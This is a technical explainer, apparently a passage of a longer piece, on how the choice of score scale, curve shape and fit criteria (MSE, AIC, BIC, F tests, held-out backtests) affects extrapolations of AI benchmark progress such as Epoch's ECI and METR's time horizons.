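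This depends on having the right ceiling. Suppose the true ceiling is 90% and the first forecaster uses the logit above, which assumes 100%. The fitted line then reaches 85% after 2.0 steps, but the true score takes 2.8. The line reaches 90% after 2.4 steps, but the true score never does. With a known floor f and ceiling k, the correct transformation is ln((p − f) / (k − p)).

Both transformations also magnify errors near the floor. On the Remote Labor Index, going from 6 successful projects to 7 changes the logit more than nine times as much as going from 120 to 121. A score of exactly 0% or 100% has no logit, so GPT-6 Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, which OpenAI also reports, would have to be left out or replaced by a slightly lower score, and the choice of replacement would affect the slope.

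The choice of scale makes a large difference even to the simplest extrapolation. On the Remote Labor Index, the record rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months. If it keeps gaining the same number of percentage points each month, it will reach 50% about 21 months after July 2026. If its logit rises by the same amount each month, it will take about 7 months, and if the score grows by the same percentage each month, about 5. The last two results are close because an S-curve is almost exponential near its floor. Two data points, with a change of procedure between them, are too little to support any of these dates, but the choice of scale alone can change the date by more than a year.

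### METR's comparison for the time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper in which METR introduced the time horizon, compares three curves with two adjustable numbers each: a straight line, an exponential, and a hyperbola, which rises toward infinity at a particular date. It fits them to the horizons of 12 frontier models released between 2019 and 2025.

The exponential fitted far better than the other two. Its R², the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, was at least 0.96 in every version of the analysis. The exponential was fitted to the logarithm of the horizon, and the horizon doubled every 207 days, with an interval from 166 to 240.

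GPT-4's horizon shows why the straight line failed. The horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and about 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. A line between those two points would put GPT-4 at more than an hour in March 2023, but METR's estimate for it was 5.4 minutes.

METR decided against curves with more than two parameters. It had only 12 models, and two parameters already fit them well, so it expected extra parameters to fit noise rather than improve predictions. It considered a double exponential, in which the logarithm of the horizon grows exponentially, and noted that this includes the ordinary exponential as a special case. It also considered a logistic curve, which eventually levels off. The early part of a logistic looks like an exponential, so without signs of a slowdown METR thought it essentially impossible to predict whether or when a plateau would come. Others have since fitted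 a sigmoid to METR's data.

That reasoning applies equally to a quadratic through the logarithms, which has three adjustable numbers. It is a good argument for a simple default, but the high R² is weaker evidence for constant exponential growth than it looks. Over a range from seconds to hours, any curve that follows the general rise will account for most of the variation. In the invented series, the line through logs has an R² of 0.989 and the quadratic through logs 0.992, yet they reach a score of 330 more than nine months apart. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* similarly warns about small samples. FrontierMath scores predicted time horizons with an R² of 0.97, higher than the 0.85 for the paper's own capability measure, but from only about ten models.

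In its paper, METR found that o3 was above the long-run trend and that progress might have been faster since 2024. An exponential was therefore the best of the three curves for the whole period, but the results for the most recent models were already consistent with a steeper one. After METR's update in November 2026, Newsroom America reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

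### Scales without a ceiling

The ECI avoids the ceiling because harder benchmarks can still separate models that score 100% on an easy one. According to Mantell and Stewart, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both had an ECI of 166 in October 2026, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher. A fitted curve can continue past those values without reaching an impossible score.

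The benchmark scores don't determine the zero point or unit size of such a scale, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets both by convention, giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 on that scale and 150 on the published ECI. The difference doesn't matter to a forecaster, because multiplying all scores by a constant or adding a constant to them leaves a straight line straight and doesn't move the target date.

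The choice of benchmarks and the curve assumed for them can also change the shape of the trend. The method assumes that one number describes a model's capability, which the paper concedes is false. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. If Epoch AI added many coding benchmarks, models that are strong at coding would probably rise on the index even though they had not changed. The main version of the method also assumes the same form of S-curve for every benchmark. That assumption determines how the gain in capability from a rise of 50% to 60% compares with the gain from a rise of 85% to 95%.

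Most models score near zero on new, hard benchmarks. These scores fall in the flat part of the S, where they contain little information about how difficult the benchmark is. According to the paper, its method may overestimate the difficulty of such benchmarks. The ratings of the most capable models depend most on these benchmarks, so the modeling matters most at the recent end of an ECI series, which also has a large influence on the curvature.

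The time horizon also has no fixed ceiling, but it works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety looked for this pattern in the Remote Labor Index and didn't find it. The models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time professionals had needed increased. The models still couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they finished some long ones in minutes. A forecaster using that benchmark therefore has to work with a percentage, which can't exceed 100%.

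### Whether capability has natural units

A more basic objection to every scale in this section is that no one has found a unit of AI capability that stays the same size along the whole scale. A thermometer has such a unit, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as one from 20 to 30. Test scores can show that one model is better than another, but how much better depends on the scale, and so does any claim that progress is linear or accelerating.

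The same progress can be a straight line on one scale and a steep upward curve on another, as with the ECI and the time horizon. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that a model's time horizon is roughly an exponential function of its capability score, C. In the paper's units, horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58). If C rises steadily by 0.55 units a year, the horizon is multiplied by 7.6 each year, which means it doubles about every four months.

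Treating the time horizon as a literal amount of capability gives odd results. METR's revised estimates are 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. In minutes, the step between them was larger than all progress from zero to Opus 4.5, but it was only a little over one doubling, compared with about 13 doublings between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. Most people would find it more sensible to count in doublings, but the measurements don't establish that this is the right scale for capability.

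A grading method can rank models in the right order while distorting the distances between them. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing the Remote Labor Index's human evaluators with an AI judge, which it calibrated on four earlier models with a combined score of 3.3%. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Opus 4.8 18.8%, while the human evaluators gave them 6.25% and 8.33%. The judge ranked the models well, but a forecaster using its scores would have seen a large jump followed by almost no progress, whereas the human scores show two moderate gains. The judge's scores were wrong because human evaluation is the benchmark's standard. Capability in general has no such standard for choosing between two scales that rank the models in the same order.

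The objection is right about claims such as "AI progress is accelerating", which nobody can check without a stated scale. It applies less to a target date, because changing the scale doesn't change the day a system reaches the target. The day a system first scores 90% on a benchmark is also the day its logit first reaches 2.2, so a forecast that the best score will reach 90% by the end of 2027 can be checked even if a percentage point isn't a natural unit. The scale does affect which date the forecaster gets from the curve, and forecasters can use later scores to check which scale gave the better forecasts.

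The scale has to stay fixed, so a forecast should name the benchmark version and test conditions, or the edition of the ECI data, that will be used to settle it.

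## Comparing the fits by MSE, RMSE and penalised scores

Once the scale is fixed, the forecaster can measure how closely each curve follows the records. In the invented series (9, 14, 18, 26 and 43 at half-year intervals), the quadratic fits much more closely than the line and reaches a score of 90 two years earlier. The standard statistical criteria give conflicting results on whether the closer fit is a reason to prefer the quadratic.

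### Mean squared error and R²

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared residuals. The line's residuals are 3, 0, −4, −4 and 5. Their squares add up to 66, so the MSE is 66 / 5 = 13.2. The quadratic's residuals are −1, 2, 0, −2 and 1, so its MSE is 10 / 5 = 2.0.

These figures are in squared points, which are hard to picture, so forecasters often report the square root instead. This root mean squared error (RMSE) is 3.63 points for the line and 1.41 for the quadratic. It is a little larger than the average miss (3.2 and 1.2 points) because squaring gives large misses extra weight.

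R² compares the squared residuals with the spread of the scores around their average. The squared distances of the five scores from their average, 22, add up to 706, so R² is 1 − 66/706 = 0.907 for the line and 1 − 10/706 = 0.986 for the quadratic. As with METR's exponential, a high R² is easy to get from a series that only rises, and the line has an R² of 0.907 even though it is 5 points below the latest record.

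MSE also depends on the units. Converting time horizons from minutes to hours divides the MSE by 3,600 without making any curve more accurate. A forecaster can use MSE to compare curves only if the curves describe the same scores in the same units.

### Why the quadratic always fits at least as well

A straight line is a quadratic with c = 0, so a quadratic fit can produce any straight line. The best least-squares quadratic therefore can't have a higher in-sample MSE than the best line.

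The same is true of every further term. In the invented series, a cubic passes exactly through all five records, so its MSE is zero and its R² is 1. It reaches 90 about eight months after the last record, six months before the quadratic does. A curve with five coefficients can pass through any five records on different dates, even if the scores are random numbers.

Extra flexibility can make predictions worse. METR's original method for estimating time horizons gives each AI its own slope for how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. A simpler version gives all AIs the same slope. It is a special case of the original, so it can't fit the data better by the measure that both minimize. Yet Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the simpler version was more accurate on 11 of 12 measures of held-out error.

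### Correcting for the extra coefficient

The simplest correction is to divide the sum of squared residuals by the degrees of freedom, which is the number of records minus the number of coefficients. The line has 5 − 2 = 3 degrees of freedom and the quadratic has 5 − 3 = 2, so their residual variances are 66 / 3 = 22 and 10 / 2 = 5. The quadratic still looks better, but its advantage has shrunk from a factor of 6.6 to 4.4.

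The F test asks whether a straight trend with random errors could easily have produced an improvement this large. It divides the reduction in squared residuals per added coefficient by the quadratic's residual variance:

F = ((66 − 10) / 1) / 5 = 11.2

If the true trend were a straight line, F with 1 and 2 degrees of freedom would be 11.2 or more about 8% of the time (p = 0.08). The usual 5% threshold requires an F of 18.5. Equivalently, the 95% confidence interval for the curvature runs from −0.6 to 4.6, so it includes a straight line and even a slight downward bend. A forecaster who had decided in advance to test only for an upward bend could halve the p-value to 0.04, so whether the curvature is significant at the 5% level depends on which test the forecaster chose.

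Information criteria instead add a penalty for each quantity that the forecaster estimates from the data. With N records, a sum of squared residuals SSE, and k estimated quantities, the three common ones are

AIC = N ln(SSE / N) + 2k
AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1) / (N − k − 1)
BIC = N ln(SSE / N) + k ln(N)

A lower penalised score is better, and only the differences in score between curves matter. The parameter count, k, usually includes the variance of the errors, so it is 3 for the line and 4 for the quadratic.

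| | Line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | 13.2 | 2.0 |
| RMSE | 3.63 | 1.41 |
| R² | 0.907 | 0.986 |
| Residual variance | 22 | 5 |
| AIC | 18.9 | 11.5 |
| BIC | 17.7 | 9.9 |
| AICc | 42.9 | undefined |

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) estimates how well a fitted curve would predict a fresh set of scores produced in the same way on the same dates. It is 7.4 lower for the quadratic, which is strong evidence for that curve by the usual rules of thumb. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a rough guide to which curve is more probable given the data, if both were equally probable beforehand. It is 7.8 lower for the quadratic. BIC's penalty per coefficient is ln(N), where N is the number of records, so it exceeds AIC's penalty of 2 only when there are at least eight records.

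AICc is AIC with a correction for small samples. For the quadratic, k = 4 (three coefficients and the error variance), so N − k − 1 = 5 − 4 − 1 = 0 and the formula divides by zero. Some software leaves the error variance out of k, which gives an AICc of 22.9 for the line and 33.5 for the quadratic, a wide margin in favour of the line. A forecaster using a spreadsheet's AICc for a five-point quadratic should check how the spreadsheet counts k.

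### Why the criteria disagree

For comparing a line with a quadratic, the F test and all three information criteria depend on the benchmark scores only through the ratio of the line's MSE to the quadratic's, which is 6.6 in the invented series. The criteria differ in how large this ratio must be before they favor the quadratic.

| Number of records | AIC | BIC | F test at 5% | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
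| 5 | 1.49 | 1.38 | 10.26 | undefined |
| 7 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 2.93 | 7.39 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.26 | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| 17 | 1.12 | 1.18 | 1.33 | 1.23 |

With 17 records, as in Epoch AI's historical series, AIC and the F test have similar thresholds for preferring the quadratic. With five, the line's MSE must be one and a half times the quadratic's under AIC and ten times under the F test. The p-value of 0.08 and the AIC difference of 7.4 therefore reflect the same evidence measured against different thresholds.

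The F test's standard is more reasonable here. AIC's penalty comes from a large-sample approximation, which works badly when three coefficients are fitted to five scores. If the true trend were a straight line with independent, normally distributed errors, AIC would still select the quadratic in about 43% of five-record series, and BIC would do so in about 48%. In a very long series, AIC would select the quadratic about 16% of the time. For the cubic, SSE is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so AIC would select the cubic under any finite penalty.

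Biologists face the same problem with growth curves. *A Fibonacci-Based Ontogenetic Discretization of Body-Mass Growth Trajectories* (2026) used AICc to choose the best established curve for each set of rodent weights. *Mono- and Polyauxic Growth Kinetics* (2025) strongly recommends AICc for deciding how many S-curves to add together, because the correction helps avoid models with too many parameters. For benchmark records, AICc becomes usable for a quadratic at six data points and reasonable at about ten.

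More records help only if they contain new information. If a forecaster copied each of the five records 100 times, both curves and both MSEs would stay the same, but the AIC difference would rise from 7.4 to about 940. A daily step line has much the same effect.

All these criteria also assume that the errors are independent and about equally large. Best-so-far records don't meet that assumption very well, because each must exceed the one before it, which partly links their errors, and the newest scores can be several times as uncertain as older ones. The calculated p-value is therefore only a rough guide, even when the formula works.

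For the five ECI records from April to November 2025, the quadratic doesn't improve the fit enough to justify its extra coefficient. The RMSE is 0.81 points for the line and 0.75 for the quadratic. The MSE ratio is 1.15, below all the thresholds for five records. The line's AIC is 1.3 lower, and the F test gives a p-value of 0.64. Even so, the quadratic reaches 160 almost four months earlier than the line. These results provide no real evidence of a bend, but a real one could easily go undetected with only five records.

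### Comparing fits on different scales

The evidence for a bend also depends on the scale. When the forecaster takes logarithms of the invented scores, the line's MSE is only 1.35 times the quadratic's. The line's AIC is 0.5 lower than the quadratic's, and the p-value rises to 0.49.

The AIC of a curve fitted to scores isn't directly comparable with that of a curve fitted to their logarithms. The line through the log scores has an AIC of −22.8, mainly because logarithms are small numbers. Adding twice the sum of the log scores (29.5) makes it comparable and raises it to 6.7, against 11.5 for the quadratic fitted to the original scores and 18.9 for the line fitted to them.

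The line fitted to the log scores has an MSE of about 2.4 when its predictions are converted back to points. That is close to the quadratic's 2.0, and the line uses one fewer coefficient. However, the two curves reach a score of 330 a year and a half apart.

### Two straight pieces instead of a bend

METR's time horizons provide real data for testing these methods, with more records than the invented series. On a log scale, a quadratic fits the record horizons much better than a single straight line does. Alone, this comparison would suggest that the doubling time has been steadily shortening.

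But a third curve, made of two straight pieces, has the lowest AIC of the three. The break fits best at March 2024 for the 50% horizon and April 2024 for the 80% horizon, the task length at which an AI succeeds four times out of five. Epoch AI also split the ECI at April 2024 and found faster progress afterward. The ECI and the horizons cover many of the same models, so Epoch AI's result is only partly independent support.

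With a log-quadratic that bends upward, each doubling takes less time than the one before, whereas with two pieces, progress sped up once and has been exponential at a constant rate since. The two fits therefore give different forecasts. Both describe the same past acceleration, so the quadratic's lower error than a single line's can't show which happened.

The two-piece curve also warrants some caution because it has four coefficients, one more than the quadratic: a starting level, two slopes and a break date. Counting the break date as a single coefficient can understate the curve's flexibility, because software tries many possible dates and keeps the best.

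With few records, a low AIC can be misleading, as the invented series shows. The best fit with two connected lines breaks in May 2025 and matches the first three records almost perfectly and the last two exactly. Its AIC is −7.0, far below the quadratic's 11.5. But the second line depends on only two scores, and a small chance variation in either would change its slope. The two-line fit reaches 330 after 8.4 years, compared with 4.3 for the quadratic.

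The time-horizon scale may also contribute to the break. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's results on 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and estimated from the data how difficulty for an AI rises with the time a task takes people. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose steadily with the logarithm of task time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

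The best models crossed much of that easy stretch around the time of the break. Lee put GPT-4's horizon at about 4 minutes in March 2023 and o1's at 40 minutes in December 2024. The tasks could therefore explain some of the apparent acceleration, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, because horizons kept growing quickly after they passed 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the overall exponential growth.

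Errors in the human completion times seem to matter less for the slope. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis treats those times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain, and a systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If it shifted all of them by the same factor, the MSE in minutes would change by a factor of about 5, while the residuals on a log scale would stay the same. ErnestScribbler could not test with the available data whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that could change the doubling time and perhaps the curvature.

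### A sigmoid fitted to METR's time horizons

One MSE comparison on METR's data supports a slowdown instead. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid, or S-curve, to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve has three adjustable numbers, for its ceiling, steepness and midpoint. Its MSE was 27.37, against 339.93 for METR's exponential, which corresponds to an RMSE of about 5 minutes instead of 18. The sigmoid's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was June 6, 2025, eight months before the preprint.

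The errors are measured in minutes, so the latest models dominate the MSE. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes, so a curve that missed it by 20% would be off by about 27 minutes. That would add 50 to the MSE of the 15 models, nearly twice the sigmoid's total. A 20% miss on GPT-4, whose horizon was 5.4 minutes, would add less than 0.1. The MSE therefore depends little on how well a curve fits the first few years, which provide most of the evidence for exponential growth.

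On a log scale, a 20% overestimate counts equally for every model. This suits the time horizon better than a scale in minutes, because the horizon's measurement error is roughly proportional to its size. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Least squares in minutes treats a half-hour error as equally serious for that model and for GPT-4, whose horizon was only a few minutes.

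METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the time horizons, so the fit minimized proportional errors. The sigmoid was fitted to minimize squared errors in minutes, and the comparison used that same measure, which gave the sigmoid an advantage. Refitting the exponential to minutes would lower its MSE, though probably not to the sigmoid's level.

A penalty for the sigmoid's extra coefficient doesn't solve this problem. With 15 models and these two MSEs, the AIC formula gives the sigmoid a score about 36 lower, and so better. But the formula assumes that both curves were fitted by minimizing the same errors, so this difference has no valid interpretation.

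Another result from the same paper shows that such comparisons can mislead. Ge and colleagues also tried models that multiply a curve for basic capability by a curve for reasoning, the step-by-step thinking that developers began to train into models in 2024. The version with exponential curves had an MSE of 2,874.67, more than eight times that of METR's exponential. Yet it becomes practically the same curve as METR's when the contribution from reasoning is set close to zero. By the nesting argument, its MSE could not have been higher if both fits had minimized MSE. It was higher because Ge and colleagues fitted these models to the AIs' successes and failures on individual tasks.

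Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison is unfair because the curves minimize different errors, and that all the errors they report are in-sample. They present the sigmoid as a plausible alternative, not a forecast. They are right on the narrower point that a good exponential fit can't rule out a coming plateau. METR had reported that its own logistic fit put the inflection point far in the future, so the inflection date clearly depends on the data and the fitting method.

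Later measurements offer a more direct test, because the sigmoid has a ceiling. The paper's text doesn't state the ceiling, but a sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's estimates as of August 2025, which were 92 minutes for o3, released in April, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The curve must have been at roughly 100 minutes in early June, so its ceiling is between about three and four hours. The original paper's estimate of 110 minutes for o3 would give the same range.

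METR had already published an estimate above the ceiling. It put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at nearly five hours on December 19, 2025, seven weeks before the date of the preprint, but the sigmoid's data ended with a model released five days before Opus 4.5. That estimate alone would not have ruled out the ceiling, since its interval extended well below three hours. On February 20, 2026, eleven days after the preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, at least three times the ceiling, and the interval began at 5.3 hours, as *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reported. METR's revisions to the measure explain little of the gap, since they lengthened GPT-5's horizon by only about 45 minutes.

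METR warns that in logistic fits generally, small differences in the early data can lead to wildly different ceilings. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that every exponential must eventually level off, since growth always meets some limit. But a forecaster can't date the slowdown from that fact, or from a low MSE on the scores before it.

The combined model with S-curves for basic capability and reasoning gave a less pessimistic forecast. It put the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026 and stayed close to METR's exponential until about July, then leveled off. Measurements from METR's task suite are unreliable above 16 hours, so they can't test that forecast precisely. In November 2026, though, Kinniment and colleagues found on newer tasks that capabilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly.

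## Testing the curves on later scores

To test the curves without waiting years for new models, a forecaster can set aside the later records, fit the curves to the earlier ones, and see which curve predicts the later scores better. Unlike AIC, this test needs no penalty for extra coefficients, because a curve that follows the noise in the early records will usually predict the later ones badly.

### Refitting with each new record

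The procedure has five steps.

1. Fit both curves to the earliest few records.
2. Extend each curve to the dates of later records.
3. Write down the difference between each later score and each curve.
4. Add the next record to the fit, and repeat until no later records are left.
5. Calculate each curve's RMSE from these held-out errors.

Statisticians call this expanding-window cross-validation because each round fits the curves to more data than the last. A quadratic needs at least three points, so the invented series (9, 14, 18, 26 and 43 at half-year intervals) allows two rounds.

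| Records in the fit | Next record | Line | Error | Quadratic | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three | 26 | 22.7 | 3.3 | 21 | 5 |
| First four | 43 | 30.5 | 12.5 | 34.25 | 8.75 |

The held-out RMSE is 9.1 points for the line and 7.1 for the quadratic, compared with in-sample values of 3.6 and 1.4. Both curves predicted scores that were too low in both rounds. The quadratic was less accurate in the first round because the gains had shrunk from 5 points to 4, which gave it a negative curvature. Its overall error is lower only because of the last record.

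The result also depends on how far ahead the curves are tested. Only the first fit can be checked a full year ahead, against the score of 43. The line predicted 27.2 and the quadratic 23, so the line was closer at that distance.

Ordinary cross-validation removes records at random and predicts them from all the others. This is unsuitable for testing a forecast, because most of the removed records are predicted partly from later ones. With the middle record removed, the quadratic fitted to the other four predicts exactly 18, the true score, and the line predicts 23. But both fits used the scores of 26 and 43, which nobody knew in January 2025. The test shows that the quadratic is good at filling a gap between known scores, but a target date always lies after the last known score.

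Some hindsight can remain even when the records are in the right order, because Epoch AI revises old ECI scores as new results come in. A strict test would use the scores that Epoch AI published at the time.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

The most thorough test of this kind on AI capabilities is Epoch AI's April 2026 study of whether progress had accelerated. It used four measures:

- the ECI, with an older result for GPT-3.5 that extends the series back to March 2022
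- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- a mathematics index, which combines results on individual questions from several benchmarks, including FrontierMath
- an index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code

Epoch AI built the last two indices with an S-curve method similar to the ECI's. It then fitted eight curves to each measure by least squares, with time t in years since the first observation.

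| Curve | Form | What it implies for the future |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | The same gain every year |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump and one change of pace |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a break, whichever has the lower BIC | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Yearly gains that grow more and more slowly |
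| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Yearly gains that grow by a fixed amount |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Yearly gains that grow at a pace set by p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Yearly gains that grow by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite score at the date t₀ |

Epoch AI's rule against negative curvature would have replaced the quadratic with the line in the first round of the invented example, lowering the quadratic's held-out RMSE from 7.1 to 6.6.

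Epoch AI prepared the data for each measure in four ways. The default was the best-so-far series. The second used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The third used the current record on each day, which forms a step line, and the fourth used daily values from straight lines joining successive records. The daily versions keep periods with many records from dominating the test. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the ECI for a year, and the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

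The first fits used data up to January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML, which gave each curve at least four or five points. After each fit, Epoch AI calculated the RMSE for the next point alone and for all points within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had chosen six months as the main horizon in advance. Four measures, four preparations and five horizons make 80 comparisons, before counting the different ways of averaging errors. A researcher who chose among them afterwards could probably find one that favored almost any curve.

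As a last step, Epoch AI tested whether the ranking was stable by removing one observation at a time (or, for daily data, one continuous tenth of the series) and ranking the curves again. A curve counted as one of the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. With 20 or fewer observations, beating the winner in one trial is enough. Epoch AI describes the method as approximate. The standard is generous, which is appropriate when one record can decide the result.

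### What predicted best

Fitting reasoning and non-reasoning models separately gave the best predictions of later scores on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started from a higher level than the others and improved two to three times as fast.

A single line did clearly worse on these three measures, but several accelerating curves did nearly as well as the split. The study is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but it gives only weak evidence about whether progress is still speeding up. Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

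On WeirdML, a single line predicted best. The benchmark allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers' recent training has not focused on such conditions. The data from before reasoning models also covered only about a year, so the test could have missed a change of pace. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, which are well suited to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) because a computer can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

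The winning curve also benefited from hindsight. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, three months after the first ECI cutoff. A forecaster in June 2024 could have fitted a quadratic but had no reason to draw a separate line for a kind of model that did not yet exist. The split's success shows that it describes the change well, but to use it, a forecaster would have needed to recognize the change soon after it happened.

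It is also uncertain whether reasoning was the cause. Developers began to use more computing power per answer, more reinforcement learning and longer written reasoning within the same few months, so the data can't separate their effects.

### One change of pace can look like a quadratic

Suppose an index gains exactly 6 points a year for two years and 14 points a year for the next two, with a new record every half-year and no measurement error. A single straight line fitted to the nine records has an RMSE of 2.6 points. A quadratic has an RMSE of 0.7 points and comes within 1.6 points of every record, even though the growth rate changes only once. With ordinary measurement error, a forecaster could easily mistake that one change for steady acceleration.

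The quadratic can match the change only by curving along its whole length. At the last record it is rising by 16.9 points a year, faster than the true rate of 14, and its yearly gain grows by another 3.5 points each year. The table gives the wait in years after the last record.

| Target, in points above the last record | Single line | Quadratic | Two lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
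| 30 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 10.4 | 4.1 | 7.1 |

The correct dates, which come from the two lines, fall between those from the linear and quadratic fits. The quadratic is about two months early for the nearest target and three years early for the most distant.

Fitting two lines also has a weakness, because the date of the break can determine the slope after it. The reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* gives an example from Anthropic's version of the index. With a break at Claude Opus 4.5, progress speeds up from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break one major model later, at Claude Opus 4.6, it speeds up from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. If extended, the steeper line would reach any distant target in less than half the time the other would take.

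### Have the latest ECI records kept to the line?

In September 2026, Epoch AI updated its two lines for the ECI. The best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024. The best non-reasoning models had gained 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that ratio, the time horizon would double roughly every four months for the reasoning models and every ten months for the non-reasoning models.

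On the day OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the upper line was already 4.7 points above the lower one, about nine months of progress at the old rate. This jump may explain why Epoch AI's earlier analysis put the ECI's acceleration in April 2024, five months before any reasoning model was available. The two lines, if extended, cross in early February 2024. A curve made of connected pieces can't include a jump, so it fits one best by starting its steeper part early.

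The September data also allow a small held-out test of the line and the quadratic. The test fits both curves to the 14 records from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 Pro (released on December 11, 2025), then predicts the scores of the four records from February to June 2026.

| Curve fitted to December 2025 | In-sample RMSE | Held-out RMSE, February to June 2026 | Prediction for mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
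| Single line | 3.3 | 2.7 | 165.1 |
| Quadratic | 2.3 | 3.6 | 179.1 |
| Line through the nine reasoning records | 1.0 | 1.8 | 166.4 |

The quadratic predicted the next four records less accurately than the single line did, although it fits the first 14 much better and the improvement would be significant in an F test (p < 0.01). By December the quadratic was rising at 21 points a year, while the records rose at about 15 points a year over the following six months. The line fitted only to the reasoning models was the most accurate, which agrees with Epoch AI's study.

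The record rose less regularly in the following months. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on June 9, and no model in the September data, which run to mid-August, beat it. By mid-August, Epoch AI's updated line was two points above the record. But in mid-November, Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page listed 173 as the best score of any model. The line extended to that date was at about 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.6 to 174.2.

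The November record of 173 was therefore about 5 points above the line. It was inside the interval if the model that set it came out after about October 20, and above the interval if the model came out earlier. Some of the gap comes from re-estimation, since the scores of four models from late 2025 are about one point higher, on average, on the same page than in the September data. The rest could be due to luck, an unusually strong model or the start of a faster trend, and one record isn't enough to tell which.

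A score of 173 changes the ranking in the small test. The quadratic from December 2025 was 6.1 points too high, the reasoning line 6.6 too low and the single line 7.9 too low. The quadratic moved from last place to first in five months, but only narrowly, and a one-point correction for re-estimation would put the reasoning line back in first place.

### A backtest from February 2025

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) published such a test, comparing six ways of predicting the best models' benchmark scores. Two used an S-curve to predict the score directly, one from the release date and the other from the computing power used in training. The other four first used a straight line to predict a general measure of capability from the date or the computing power, and then an S-curve to turn that measure into a benchmark score.

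The two general measures were the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers, and PC-1, the single number that best summarizes a model's results across many benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. They sorted the models by date into four groups of about equal size, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the groups before it. The table gives the RMSE for the best models, in percentage points.

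| General measure | From release date | From computing power |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct) | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

The best methods predicted a general measure from the release date, then predicted the benchmark score from that measure. This supports extrapolating broad indices and using an S-curve only at the end, to get a percentage. The study used only a straight line in the first step, so it doesn't show whether a quadratic would have done better there.

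Pimpale and colleagues made their forecasts with the second-best method, Elo, because Elo ratings were available for almost all the leading models. They made one set of forecasts for models in a simple scaffold and another for the best publicly reported results.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Target | Central date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, simple scaffold | 54% | 90% | January 2028 | not stated |
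| SWE-bench Verified, best reported | 87% | 90% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench, best reported | 66% | 90% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.0, the level of human experts | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

SWE-bench Verified tests models on fixing real software bugs, Cybench on hacking challenges, and RE-Bench on machine-learning research tasks. The RE-Bench forecast has an interval almost eight years wide, so hardly any outcome could have contradicted it.

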